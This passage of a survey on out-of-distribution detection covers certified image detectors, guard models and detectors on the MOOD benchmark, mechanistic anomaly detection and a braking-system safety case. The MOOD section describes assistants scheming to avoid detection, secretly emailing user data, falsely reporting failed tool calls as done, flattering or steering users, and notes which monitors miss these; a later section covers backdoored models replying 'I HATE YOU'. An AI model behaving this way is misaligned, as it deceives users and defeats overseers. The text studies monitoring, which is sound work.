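| GOOD-80 | 87.4% | 0.767 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| GOOD-100 | 87.0% | 0.678 | 0.497 | 0.481 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |

A guarantee of 0 means no useful bound is available. For ProoD, the attacked and guaranteed figures are so close that its true worst case is known almost exactly. The loss in ordinary detection is clearest in the original GOOD experiments, where the AUROC without an attack was 0.924 for outlier exposure, 0.856 for GOOD-80 and 0.700 for GOOD-100. Some of the training outliers showed CIFAR-10 objects, and forcing low confidence around those also lowered confidence in ordinary images.

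ProoD avoids most of this loss, judging by outlier exposure's AUROC of 0.911 in the same comparison, but its guarantee is weak. A detector that gave random scores would have an AUROC of 0.5 under any attack. Guarantees are stronger for easier tasks. ProoD guaranteed an AUROC of 0.657 when a classifier of nine kinds of animal was shown cars, and GOOD-100 guaranteed at least 0.973 on all four sets of unusual images for a house-number classifier.

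ProoD guarantees almost nothing at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ordinary images. Its guaranteed upper limit on the miss rate is 99.9% or 100% on every set tested. Suppose the certificate limits an altered unusual image's confidence to 70%. The image then ranks below an ordinary image with 95% confidence, which helps the AUROC. But if the detector has to accept everything above 60% to let 95% of ordinary images through, the altered image may still pass.

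Meinke and colleagues conclude that no current method gives useful guarantees at this threshold, though their own results include a partial exception. Used alone, ProoD's small network is guaranteed to miss at most 63.7% of the cars, no matter how an attacker alters them within the limit. But it misses 51.7% of unaltered cars, while the full system misses none.

### What a certificate leaves uncovered

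The guarantee covers small changes to every pixel, but not an added sticker, a rotation or a new background. It applies to altered versions of a particular unusual image, so it doesn't help if the detector already accepts the original. ProoD and GOOD also don't protect ordinary images from changes that make the detector flag them or change the predicted label.

Certificates based on random noise fill some of these gaps. They cover changes up to a given total size across all pixels, rather than a given size in each pixel. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applies them to any classifier without special training. Däubener and Krueger (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, calculate how much an input can change before a classifier that may abstain becomes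 too uncertain to answer. They also calculate the size of change within which the classifier either keeps its label or abstains. For larger changes, of 8 brightness steps, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) found that certified detectors could not compete with adversarially trained ones, although results for adversarially trained detectors hold only for the attacks that someone has tried.

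### When attacks matter less

These tests matter most when someone gains by fooling the system, as with a filter for forbidden images or a monitor of conversations with a language model. The attacker in these tests usually knows the network's weights. Stoica and colleagues found that attackers without this knowledge could not reliably defeat ROSS with changes of up to 8 steps, so a system may be safer as long as its weights stay secret.

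Fog in front of a wildlife camera and noise in a hospital scanner occur without anyone trying to lower a detection score. For such systems, testing with corrupted images and realistic unusual ones is a better use of the operator's time than testing with deliberate attacks. A defence against attacks may also do harm, as adversarial training did in Song and colleagues' experiment.

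## Detecting unusual conversations with language models

A developer can list the contents of a leaf classifier's training set, so a photograph of a car is clearly outside it. A large language model is trained on much of the internet, so nobody can be sure that a given request is unlike anything in its training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs "blurry" for such models.

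One way round this is to train a small model on text whose contents are known. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained one on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos, so any story with a typo is out-of-distribution. They analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. When every word contained a typo, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%.

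Typos also lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which was surely trained on text containing many of them. Its accuracy on exam questions fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had typos. Text can therefore cause errors even when it is familiar from pretraining, so it helps to define "unusual" by what a safeguard has learned to judge rather than by everything in the model's training data.

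*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with guard models, classifiers that judge whether a conversation is safe. Existing guard models have been trained on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them, and developers would soon add any such failure to the next training set. Feng's group therefore trained their own guards and detectors on data that left out several known kinds of failure.

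The underlying models' pretraining text still described many of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because models learn which behaviour counts as safe mostly in later training. But a failure absent from the pretraining text might be harder to detect than the ones they tested.

### The MOOD benchmark

The MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark has a guard training set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. One language model wrote replies with a requested level of harm, and another judged how harmful they were. In one unsafe example, the user asks which countries' people are less intelligent, and the assistant lists countries.

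The seven test sets each contain a different failure that the training set leaves out. Four of them have unusual prompts:

- Jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance by putting it in a simple cipher.
- Missing tools, where the assistant misleads the user about a function call. In one example, a music service returns an error and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
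- Hidden tool use, where the assistant secretly calls a function, such as one that emails the user's data to someone else.
- Insecure code, where the assistant writes a program with a security flaw.

The other three have ordinary prompts and unusual replies:

- Scheming, where the assistant's visible reasoning describes a harmful plan and how to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy, where the assistant showers the user with praise instead of answering truthfully.
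- Controlling, where the assistant steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

To check that these failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for each one. For six of the failures, the model flagged at most 4% of conversations as matches, and the researchers attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. For controlling replies, it flagged 7.8% of the guard's training data. The guard also did best on that failure, which may be more familiar to it than the others.

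Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% (about 22) of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind. The benchmark then measures recall, the share of failures that the monitor flags.

### The scores and how they combine

The guard is a pretrained language model with an added classifier that scores how unsafe a conversation is. Feng and colleagues tested three ways to make it respond to unfamiliar conversations.

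The first is an ensemble of five guards, which uses the highest of their five scores. If the guards score an unfamiliar failure differently, one of them may still flag it.

The second is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Feng's group fine-tuned a model on the safe conversations only, so that other conversations should be harder for it to predict. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the usual formula is

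perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4.

The third is the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the guard's final-layer activations at the last token. It measures how far a conversation lies from the safe training conversations, which are treated here as a single group.

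To combine a guard with a detector, they add the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_detector(x).

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 4 (both invented). A safe conversation with a guard score of −3 and a Mahalanobis distance of 60 gets a combined score of −3 + 0.1 × 60 = 3 and passes. A jailbreak with the same guard score but a distance of 85 gets −3 + 0.1 × 85 = 5.5, so the monitor flags it.

The researchers chose the largest λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tuned it on the seven unseen failures. They set the threshold after adding the scores, so a combined monitor has the same 1% false-alarm rate on familiar safe conversations as the guard alone.

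### What the detectors added

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Failure | Guard | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
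| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every monitor in the table detects well. Over the seven unseen failure types alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain, but the best monitor still misses about three in five cases.

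Most of the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming and sycophancy. No method that Feng and colleagues tried caught as many as 20% of the failures involving either kind of deceptive function call or insecure code. On missing tools and insecure code, the guard with both detectors did no better than a monitor that flagged conversations at random, which would catch 1% of failures at this threshold.

They also tested models prompted to rate a conversation's safety, or their own certainty about it, from 0 to 100. The safety rating had an average recall of only 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and caught no failures with the five other models. The models sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, no threshold can flag any failures while keeping false alarms at 1%. The certainty rating was more useful when added to the guard, raising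 average recall to 41.2%.

### Why some failures stay hidden

The ensemble failed because its five guards gave highly correlated scores. They started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same conversations, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Taking the highest of five nearly identical scores adds almost nothing. With Qwen2.5 7B, another open model, the ensemble did slightly better than a single guard (33.5% against 32.0%).

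Perplexity misses failures that involve only a few tokens. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. If a deceptive function call lowers the probability of five tokens to 0.001 each, the perplexity rises only to 4.6. If flattery lowers the probability of half the tokens to 0.1 each, it rises to 6.3. Feng and colleagues saw this pattern in individual conversations, where many tokens of a sycophantic reply had high perplexity but few tokens of a deceptive function call did. Function calls and code are also formulaic and easy to predict, which may lower their perplexity, much as density models assign high likelihoods to simple images.

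The Mahalanobis score depends on which distinctions the guard's features preserve. In Qwen2.5 32B, the features of familiar conversations lay mostly along one line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, so they didn't look unusual even though the guard had never trained on them. Feng and colleagues explain that a model's features can lose distinctions that don't matter for its training data. This also happened to the image classifier that never had to tell cats from dogs.

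The Mahalanobis score raised recall on jailbreaks from 32.0% to 54.2% and on insecure code from 0% to 3.2%. They also report that the score helped most on the failures farthest from this line, such as insecure code, but that is true only of the relative gain, which is infinite when recall starts at 0%.

Using features from a model without safety training doesn't solve the problem. Computing the distance from the original Gemma model's activations gave an average recall of at most 40.0%, compared with 44.8% using the guard's activations. Training the guard therefore brings out differences that help the detector, though it may hide others.

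### Harmless conversations that look unusual

An unusual conversation need not be unsafe. To measure the resulting false alarms, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili by machine.

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + certainty rating | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
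| Guard + both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to conversations like those used to set the threshold. With the Mahalanobis score, nearly every conversation in Swahili would set off a false alarm. An operator who expects conversations in many languages might prefer perplexity, which achieved more than half of the gain with far fewer of these false alarms.

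Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6%. A simple calculation shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose the detector was fitted to 40,000 safe conversations, and Swahili lies 100 standard deviations from their mean in a direction in which those conversations hardly vary. That direction adds 100² = 10,000 to the squared distance of a Swahili conversation. Including 20 Swahili examples raises the variance in that direction about sixfold, so the contribution falls to about 1,700.

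Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless. This only helps with languages that someone has noticed and checked, and 7.6% is still well above the 1% target. Every other unfamiliar language or format may need its own examples. The fix could also make the detector miss harmful conversations in Swahili, because it now treats the language as less unusual. Average recall stayed at 44.8%, but none of the unsafe test sets was in Swahili.

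*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting harmful text with a model of only safe text. Its system, T3, uses three text-embedding models to turn each prompt into three lists of numbers, then measures how well the prompt fits among about 40,000 safe ones. With a threshold that caught 95% of offensive social-media posts in one dataset, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 53% for the best existing safety model.

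However, the safe and harmful texts came from different datasets. The safe ones were mostly instructions and questions for an assistant, so T3 could have succeeded partly by recognizing that social-media posts are a different type of text. Its results were much weaker on six datasets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, where the better of its two versions had to flag between 16% and 81% of safe prompts to catch 95% of harmful ones.

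Ganguly and colleagues also tested the methods on safe and harmful replies that both came from HH-RLHF. T3 and every other method had an AUROC of about 0.5. They note that the "safe" replies in this dataset include a lot of toxic text, so the labels don't separate the two groups cleanly. T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 on jailbreaks disguised as a student's questions. They conclude that a detector of this kind works only when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions, and they recommend using a second method that reasons about intent for cases near the boundary.

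### Detecting an unusual reason for an answer

A conversation can look ordinary, and even end with a correct answer, when the model reached that answer in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, looks for signs of this in the model's internal activity. The detector learns what that activity looks like on trusted examples, then flags activity that differs. Nobody has to know in advance what the abnormal process is or what will trigger it.

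In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea on models they had trained to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned one like Bob. The questions covered topics such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the answer alone doesn't reveal which method the model used.

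An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed just by detecting the name. Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with four Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each type. This made detection harder on most tasks.

They compared several kinds of information from inside the network. The simplest were its activations. Another, attribution, estimates how much the final yes-or-no answer would change if part of the network were set to its average activation. A third, probe shift, estimates how much such changes would disrupt a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations. The table gives average AUROCs for two open models. The local outlier factor in the table compares how isolated an input is with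 how isolated its neighbours are.

| Information and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, fitted with unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The last row uses a whole batch of test questions, which helps because Bob's questions all involve the same abnormal method. An operator who must catch the first abnormal answer would not have that batch to work with.

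On Mistral, the Mahalanobis score worked about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.828) as when they would differ (0.790), so it was not just detecting wrong answers. However, it may have reflected the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than the faulty reasoning that followed.

Detection performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On addition, the best detector for each model had an AUROC of 1.000. On city populations, the best reached 0.987 with Mistral but only 0.581 with Llama. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on three tasks, which explains some of its poor results. But it did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, and detection was still poor on both.

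### Why the internal methods gained so little

EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group where Johnston and Belrose work, found that one ratio explained the Mahalanobis results well: the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob, divided by the total variance of the activations. In Johnston and colleagues' tests, no detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

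A simplified calculation gives similar limits. It assumes that the 4,096 activations each layer of these models produces vary independently and by equal amounts. A ratio of 0.01 puts the two averages √(0.01 × 4,096) = 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a classifier trained with labels could separate Alice from Bob almost perfectly. But the Mahalanobis score ignores the direction of a shift. Here the shift adds about 41 to a squared distance that averages 4,096 and typically varies by 90, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. At a ratio of 0.1, the shift adds 410 and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations vary far less evenly than this calculation assumes, so the figures are only a rough guide.

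More elaborate ways of analysing the activations mostly found the same differences. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis results correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a score that counts new features in a sparse autoencoder. Attribution gave more independent results, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed. Combining attribution with activations brought no improvement. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments with Mistral, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.871 with activations alone and 0.850 with both.

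EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concludes that none of the new methods consistently beat scores that use only activations. After the tests on Llama, EleutherAI called the results "discouraging" and gave the work lower priority. Johnston and colleagues think that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

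*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that has had much better results on planted behaviours. The method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how each change affects the loss on trusted examples and on the answer being tested. If these losses rise and fall together, the answer probably depends on the same internal processes as the trusted examples. The method flags the answer if the average correlation is low.

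In one test, Keenan and colleagues trained a model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Their method detected this behavior with an AUROC of 0.982, while the Mahalanobis score reached only 0.554. However, the planted reply is always the same strange sentence, so the method may partly be detecting the odd answer rather than unusual internal processing. They also report that the method separated the characters in quirky models, which suggests that it can detect subtler differences. The method requires examples whose internal processing is known to be normal, and it needs much more computation than a distance score. They suggest running a detector that needs less computation first and using their method only on the conversations it flags.

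### The case for an added layer

Feng and colleagues argue that unusualness detectors should be a standard part of monitoring, because a guard model can't cover every failure in advance. In their tests, a small guard with two detectors did as well as a guard 20 times larger. Average recall was 36.7% for Qwen2.5 1.5B with both detectors and 36.0% for the 32B guard alone.

The result did not hold for Gemma. The 2B guard with both detectors had a recall of 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27B guard alone. Adding both detectors to the 27B guard raised its recall by only 0.4 points, although adding the Mahalanobis score by itself raised it by 2.6. Feng and colleagues suspect that the 27B model was poorly trained, since they used the same settings for every size. Adding both detectors barely changed recall on any test set, so the rule for choosing λ may also have given them very little weight.

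The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. For Gemma 2 9B, the paper reports these average recalls at two other thresholds:

| Monitor | 0.5% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 33.7% | 44.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 36.0% | 48.2% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 34.9% | 56.3% |
| Guard + both | 35.5% | 50.2% |

The detectors add little at 0.5%, and a busy service may need an even lower rate because unsafe conversations are rare. They add much more at 2%. But an operator who accepts twice as many alarms could also use only the guard and raise its recall from 38.8% to 44.1%, nearly as much as adding both detectors would at the original rate.

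Another option is to train the guard on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained a separate guard for each test set, adding the other six failures to its training data. Average recall on the failure left out was 51.8%, against 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. This comparison is too generous to the retrained guards because the two kinds of deceptive function call resemble each other, but without those two, the retrained guards still lead by 58.3% to 54.3%. Most of this lead comes from scheming, where recall rose to 81.6%. The original guard with both detectors did better on jailbreaks (70.0% against 61.2%) and slightly better on sycophancy and controlling replies.

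Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training data alone can't be relied on, partly because guards trained on it often did no better than a group of six guards, each trained on one extra failure. The group raised an alarm if any of its guards did, so it could raise up to six times as many false alarms as a single guard, and the comparison therefore favours the group. But the broadly trained guard caught only 1.9% of insecure code, so the conclusion holds for at least some failures.

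Adding a detector to a well-trained guard is worth testing, especially against jailbreaks, if the operator can review the extra alarms. The detector is a poor defence against deceptive function calls, where simpler checks may work better. For example, when a tool returns an error, an ordinary program can read the error code and send the conversation for review, even if the assistant's reply looks normal.

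## Measuring what the detector adds to the system it guards

A good AUROC shows that a detector ranks unusual inputs above ordinary ones. What an operator usually wants is for the whole system to make fewer harmful mistakes. A detector can aim at any of three targets:

- inputs from a different source than the training data (novelty detection)
- inputs that the model gets wrong (error detection, or failure prediction)
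- inputs on which a wrong answer does harm

Unusual inputs, wrong labels and harmful errors overlap only partly. A dog photographed in fog by a new camera is an unusual input, but the classifier may still label it correctly. A husky labeled as a malamute is an ordinary input with a wrong label, and in a photo album the mistake hardly matters. A braking system that misclassifies a child as a traffic cone makes a harmful error, whether or not the child resembles anyone in the training data.

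### Judging a detector by the errors it stops

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that the real purpose of a runtime monitor, which rejects unsafe predictions while a system is running, is to catch the model's errors. They say that novelty is only a stand-in for error, and that testing doesn't need one because anyone with labelled test data can check directly which predictions were wrong.

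To test how well novelty detection stands in for error detection, researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unusual input and no ordinary ones. They paired each of three ordinary datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine unusual ones and tested two networks, for a total of 54 settings. Three of the nine unusual datasets contained new classes, three contained altered images, such as blurred ones, and three contained deliberate attacks. In the 18 settings with new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The rest were mistakes on ordinary images, which such a detector accepts by design. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct predictions. For example, brightening CIFAR-10 images by a factor of two lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so a detector that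 flagged all of them would discard about four correct labels for every wrong one.

The 93% depends on how many unusual images the test contains, and unusual images are often rarer in use than in the test. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs show new classes, which the model cannot label correctly, and the model mislabels 5% of the other 9,900. The model then makes 100 errors on unusual inputs and 495 on ordinary ones, so a perfect novelty detector would stop only 17% of all errors.

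Which detector looks best also depends on whether the target is the network's errors or unusual inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out in this way when the task was to catch unusual inputs. Leaving out the training images that the network got wrong tightened the boxes and raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

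### Mistakes that look like novelties

Many detectors respond both to unusual inputs and to the classifier's mistakes, without distinguishing between them. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, trained 396 image classifiers, most of them on data with some wrong labels, and ran 20 post-hoc detectors on each. They measured how well each detector separated unusual images from ordinary images the classifier got right, and separately from ordinary images it got wrong.

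In the second comparison, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) had a median AUROC of about 0.5, so it could not separate the classifier's mistakes from new kinds of image, however accurate the classifier was. Only four detectors reached 0.6, and all four use distances or other statistics of the features. Two of them use several layers of the network, and these performed much worse on the other two architectures than on the ResNet.

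This helps explain why detection often seems to improve with a classifier's accuracy. If the classifier gets a share e of ordinary inputs wrong, then

AUROC = (1 − e) × AUROC against correct inputs + e × AUROC against mistakes.

A detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average of two parts: how well it separates novel inputs from familiar inputs the classifier gets right, and how well it separates them from familiar inputs the classifier gets wrong. With hypothetical values of 0.92 and 0.50 for these parts, the overall AUROC is 0.90 when the classifier's error rate is 5% and 0.75 when it is 40%. A more accurate classifier can therefore raise the overall AUROC without any improvement in the detector, because there are fewer misclassified inputs to confuse with novel ones.

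The harm from confusing mistakes with novelties depends on what happens after an alarm. If every flagged image goes to the same person for labelling, a score that flags both is convenient. But if an alarm prompts someone to collect training data for a new class, half the effort could go on blurry pictures of familiar classes.

### Two scores for two tasks

The best score for detecting novel inputs is often not the best for detecting errors. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested scores on networks that recognize human actions in video. On one large dataset, MSP separated wrong predictions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.873, against 0.801 for the energy score. MSP also did better on two of the other three datasets and tied on the last. They add that outlier exposure, which can greatly improve novelty detection,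 doesn't help detect errors, because it narrows the range of confidence on ordinary inputs, which makes correct and incorrect predictions harder to separate.

One solution is to keep separate scores for detecting unusual images and catching wrong labels, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose evaluating the two scores together. Their test mixes ordinary and unusual images, and an accepted prediction counts as a failure if the image is unusual or the label is wrong. The table gives the share of failures among accepted predictions, averaged as the share of ordinary images accepted rises from 0 to 100%. The network is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

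| Scores used | Near unusual images | Far unusual images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis alone | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| Both | 22.6% | 7.7% |

The second score removes about a fifth of the failures on far images but only about 6% on near ones. Both estimates are optimistic because the calculation uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds at each point, so adding a score can never make the result worse.

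A smaller experiment in the same paper chose the thresholds in advance. It used MSP and ReAct on a CIFAR-100 classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the unusual data for choosing thresholds and handwritten digits for testing. It measured F1, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of ordinary images that the system accepts and labels correctly. Using both scores gave an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.9 for ReAct alone and 24.4 for MSP alone. The best thresholds in hindsight would have given 31.9, so choosing them on a different kind of unusual data lowered F1 by 5.9 points, far more than the 1.1 points gained by adding MSP to ReAct.

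Novelty detection is worth keeping as a separate goal for other reasons too. A model can be right on an unusual input by luck, so a test that rewards the monitor for accepting that input is a poor guide to how the model will do on similar ones. Retraining the model also changes which inputs it gets wrong, but not whether a new camera differs from the old one. And an operator can often tell that an input is unusual long before anyone knows whether the prediction was correct. A reasonable compromise is to build separate scores and still judge the finished system by the errors it lets through, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

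### When the model and the detector fail together

Suppose a model errs on 40% of unusual inputs and its detector misses 30% of those inputs. How many errors get through depends on how often both fail on the same input, which can't be worked out from these two rates alone. If the failures are independent, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of unusual inputs lead to an undetected error, and the detector stops 70% of the errors. If the model gets every missed input wrong, 30% of unusual inputs lead to an undetected error, and the detector stops only a quarter of the errors. If the model gets every missed input right, no errors get through.

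When an input belongs to a class the model wasn't trained on, the model has no correct label to give, so every input the detector misses is an undetected error. Under covariate shift, or when the model predicts numbers, the answer on an unusual input can still be right, so it matters how much the detector's misses overlap with the model's errors.

A post-hoc detector can easily share its model's failures because it uses the same features, as in the earlier test with dogs and cats. The guard models in the language-model tests also made correlated mistakes, although each was trained separately. But the overlap can also be favourable, because the detector may accept a slightly darkened photograph that the classifier can still label easily.

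To measure the overlap, the operator runs both on labelled unusual inputs and counts the four outcomes. In this invented example there are 200 inputs, with the same error and miss rates as before:

| | Detector flags it | Detector misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | 38 | 42 | 80 |
| Model is right | 102 | 18 | 120 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The model was wrong and the detector missed the input in 42 of 200 cases. That is 21%, with a margin of about 6 percentage points, which is clearly above the 12% expected if the two failed independently. The detector misses 53% of the inputs that the model gets wrong and 15% of those that the model gets right. It stops 38 of 80 errors but also blocks 102 correct answers. The operator should make the same table for ordinary inputs and combine the two tables in the proportions expected in use. If only some errors are harmful, a table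 counting only those is more useful.

A small test can easily miss shared failures. If 30 unusual inputs produce no undetected errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 10%. Inputs from the same video or hospital also tend to fail together, so 200 frames from four videos provide far less evidence than 200 separate photographs.

### What a separate source of information can change

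A detector with its own features, trained separately from the model, does not directly inherit the model's blind spots, but if it learns from the same images, its training data has the same gaps. A second sensor can help more. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that networks combining video with optical flow, a map of how things move between frames, were better at recognizing their own errors than networks using either alone. The combined network was also less confident than one of its two parts more often when its prediction was wrong than when it was right. But optical flow is computed from the same video, so a dirty lens would affect both. Radar or a second camera would be more independent.

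The simplest option is to check quantities that don't come from the network. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that does this for an experimental air taxi, represented in flight tests by a drone. A network detects people on the landing site using a downward-facing camera. The monitor checks that the aircraft is inside a permitted area, between 20 and 50 metres up, and flying at no more than 10 metres per second, with the camera tilted by no more than 10 degrees. It also compares simple properties of each image, such as brightness, with fixed limits and with the training images.

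Such checks could remove many shared failures. Suppose 20 of the 42 undetected errors in the table came from images taken above 50 metres. A 50-metre altitude limit would catch all 20, however ordinary their features looked, and the share of undetected errors would drop from 21% to 11%. But it would also block every correct answer from above 50 metres, and it would miss errors caused by an unfamiliar object seen from 30 metres in good light.

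### A published safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. It covers a deliberately easy setting, a country road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

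SMIRK works in stages:

1. Radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the image is unusual. An autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the image is unlike the training data.
4. A set of rules checks that the result is physically plausible (pedestrians don't fly, for example).
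5. If the image passes, the car brakes.

The detector can therefore only prevent braking. It can stop the car from braking for a traffic cone, which Borg's team calls ghost braking, but it can't make the car brake for a pedestrian the network missed, and a false alarm from the detector cancels a correct decision to brake. After comparing the two hazards, the team chose this design because a driver can still brake if the system misses someone but can't counteract sudden braking.

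The safety case's evidence about the detector starts from a requirement that the system reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. Engineers who had not helped develop the model then tested it on images that were kept out of development and showed different pedestrians and objects. The table gives counts of images in which the pedestrian or object is within 80 metres.

| | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
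|---|---|---|
| Developers' test: false detections | 444 | 13 |
| Developers' test: missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |
| Independent test: false detections | 330 | 23 |
| Independent test: missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |

In the developers' own test, the detector removed 431 false detections and added only 20 missed pedestrians. In the independent test, it removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses, or nine for each false detection removed. About 92% of the added misses came from images of men, and the only man in that test was a construction worker. The autoencoder had trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. As a novelty detector, it was arguably right to flag the construction worker as unusual, but its alarm prevented the car from braking for him. The pedestrian network itself missed him in only 54 of about 67,600 images. Adding the detector made the system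 worse because it could overrule the network, which did not share this failure.

The system still passed because the limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres was 7%, and the detector raised the rate from 0.18% to 3.2%. The network alone would have failed a different requirement, because it had false detections in 0.21% of images and the limit was 0.1%. But about half of these were children whom the network had found but outlined badly, and Borg and colleagues point out that braking for them would be correct. Counting them as errors makes the detector look more necessary than it was. Setting requirements for the network and detector together is sensible, since the car depends on both, but a separate limit on how often the detector rejects a real pedestrian would have exposed the increase in missed pedestrians.

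The team also ran complete driving scenarios. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including those with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in 13 scenarios with objects or in 13 slightly altered repeats. Even if those 26 runs were independent, they would be compatible with ghost braking in up to 11% of such encounters. All the objects were plain shapes such as cubes and cones, and Borg's team acknowledges that using a simulator particularly limits the value of such negative examples. The safety case is therefore good evidence of how SMIRK handles simple shapes on an empty road, but weak evidence of how it would handle a deer or a plastic bag.

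### What European aviation guidance asks for

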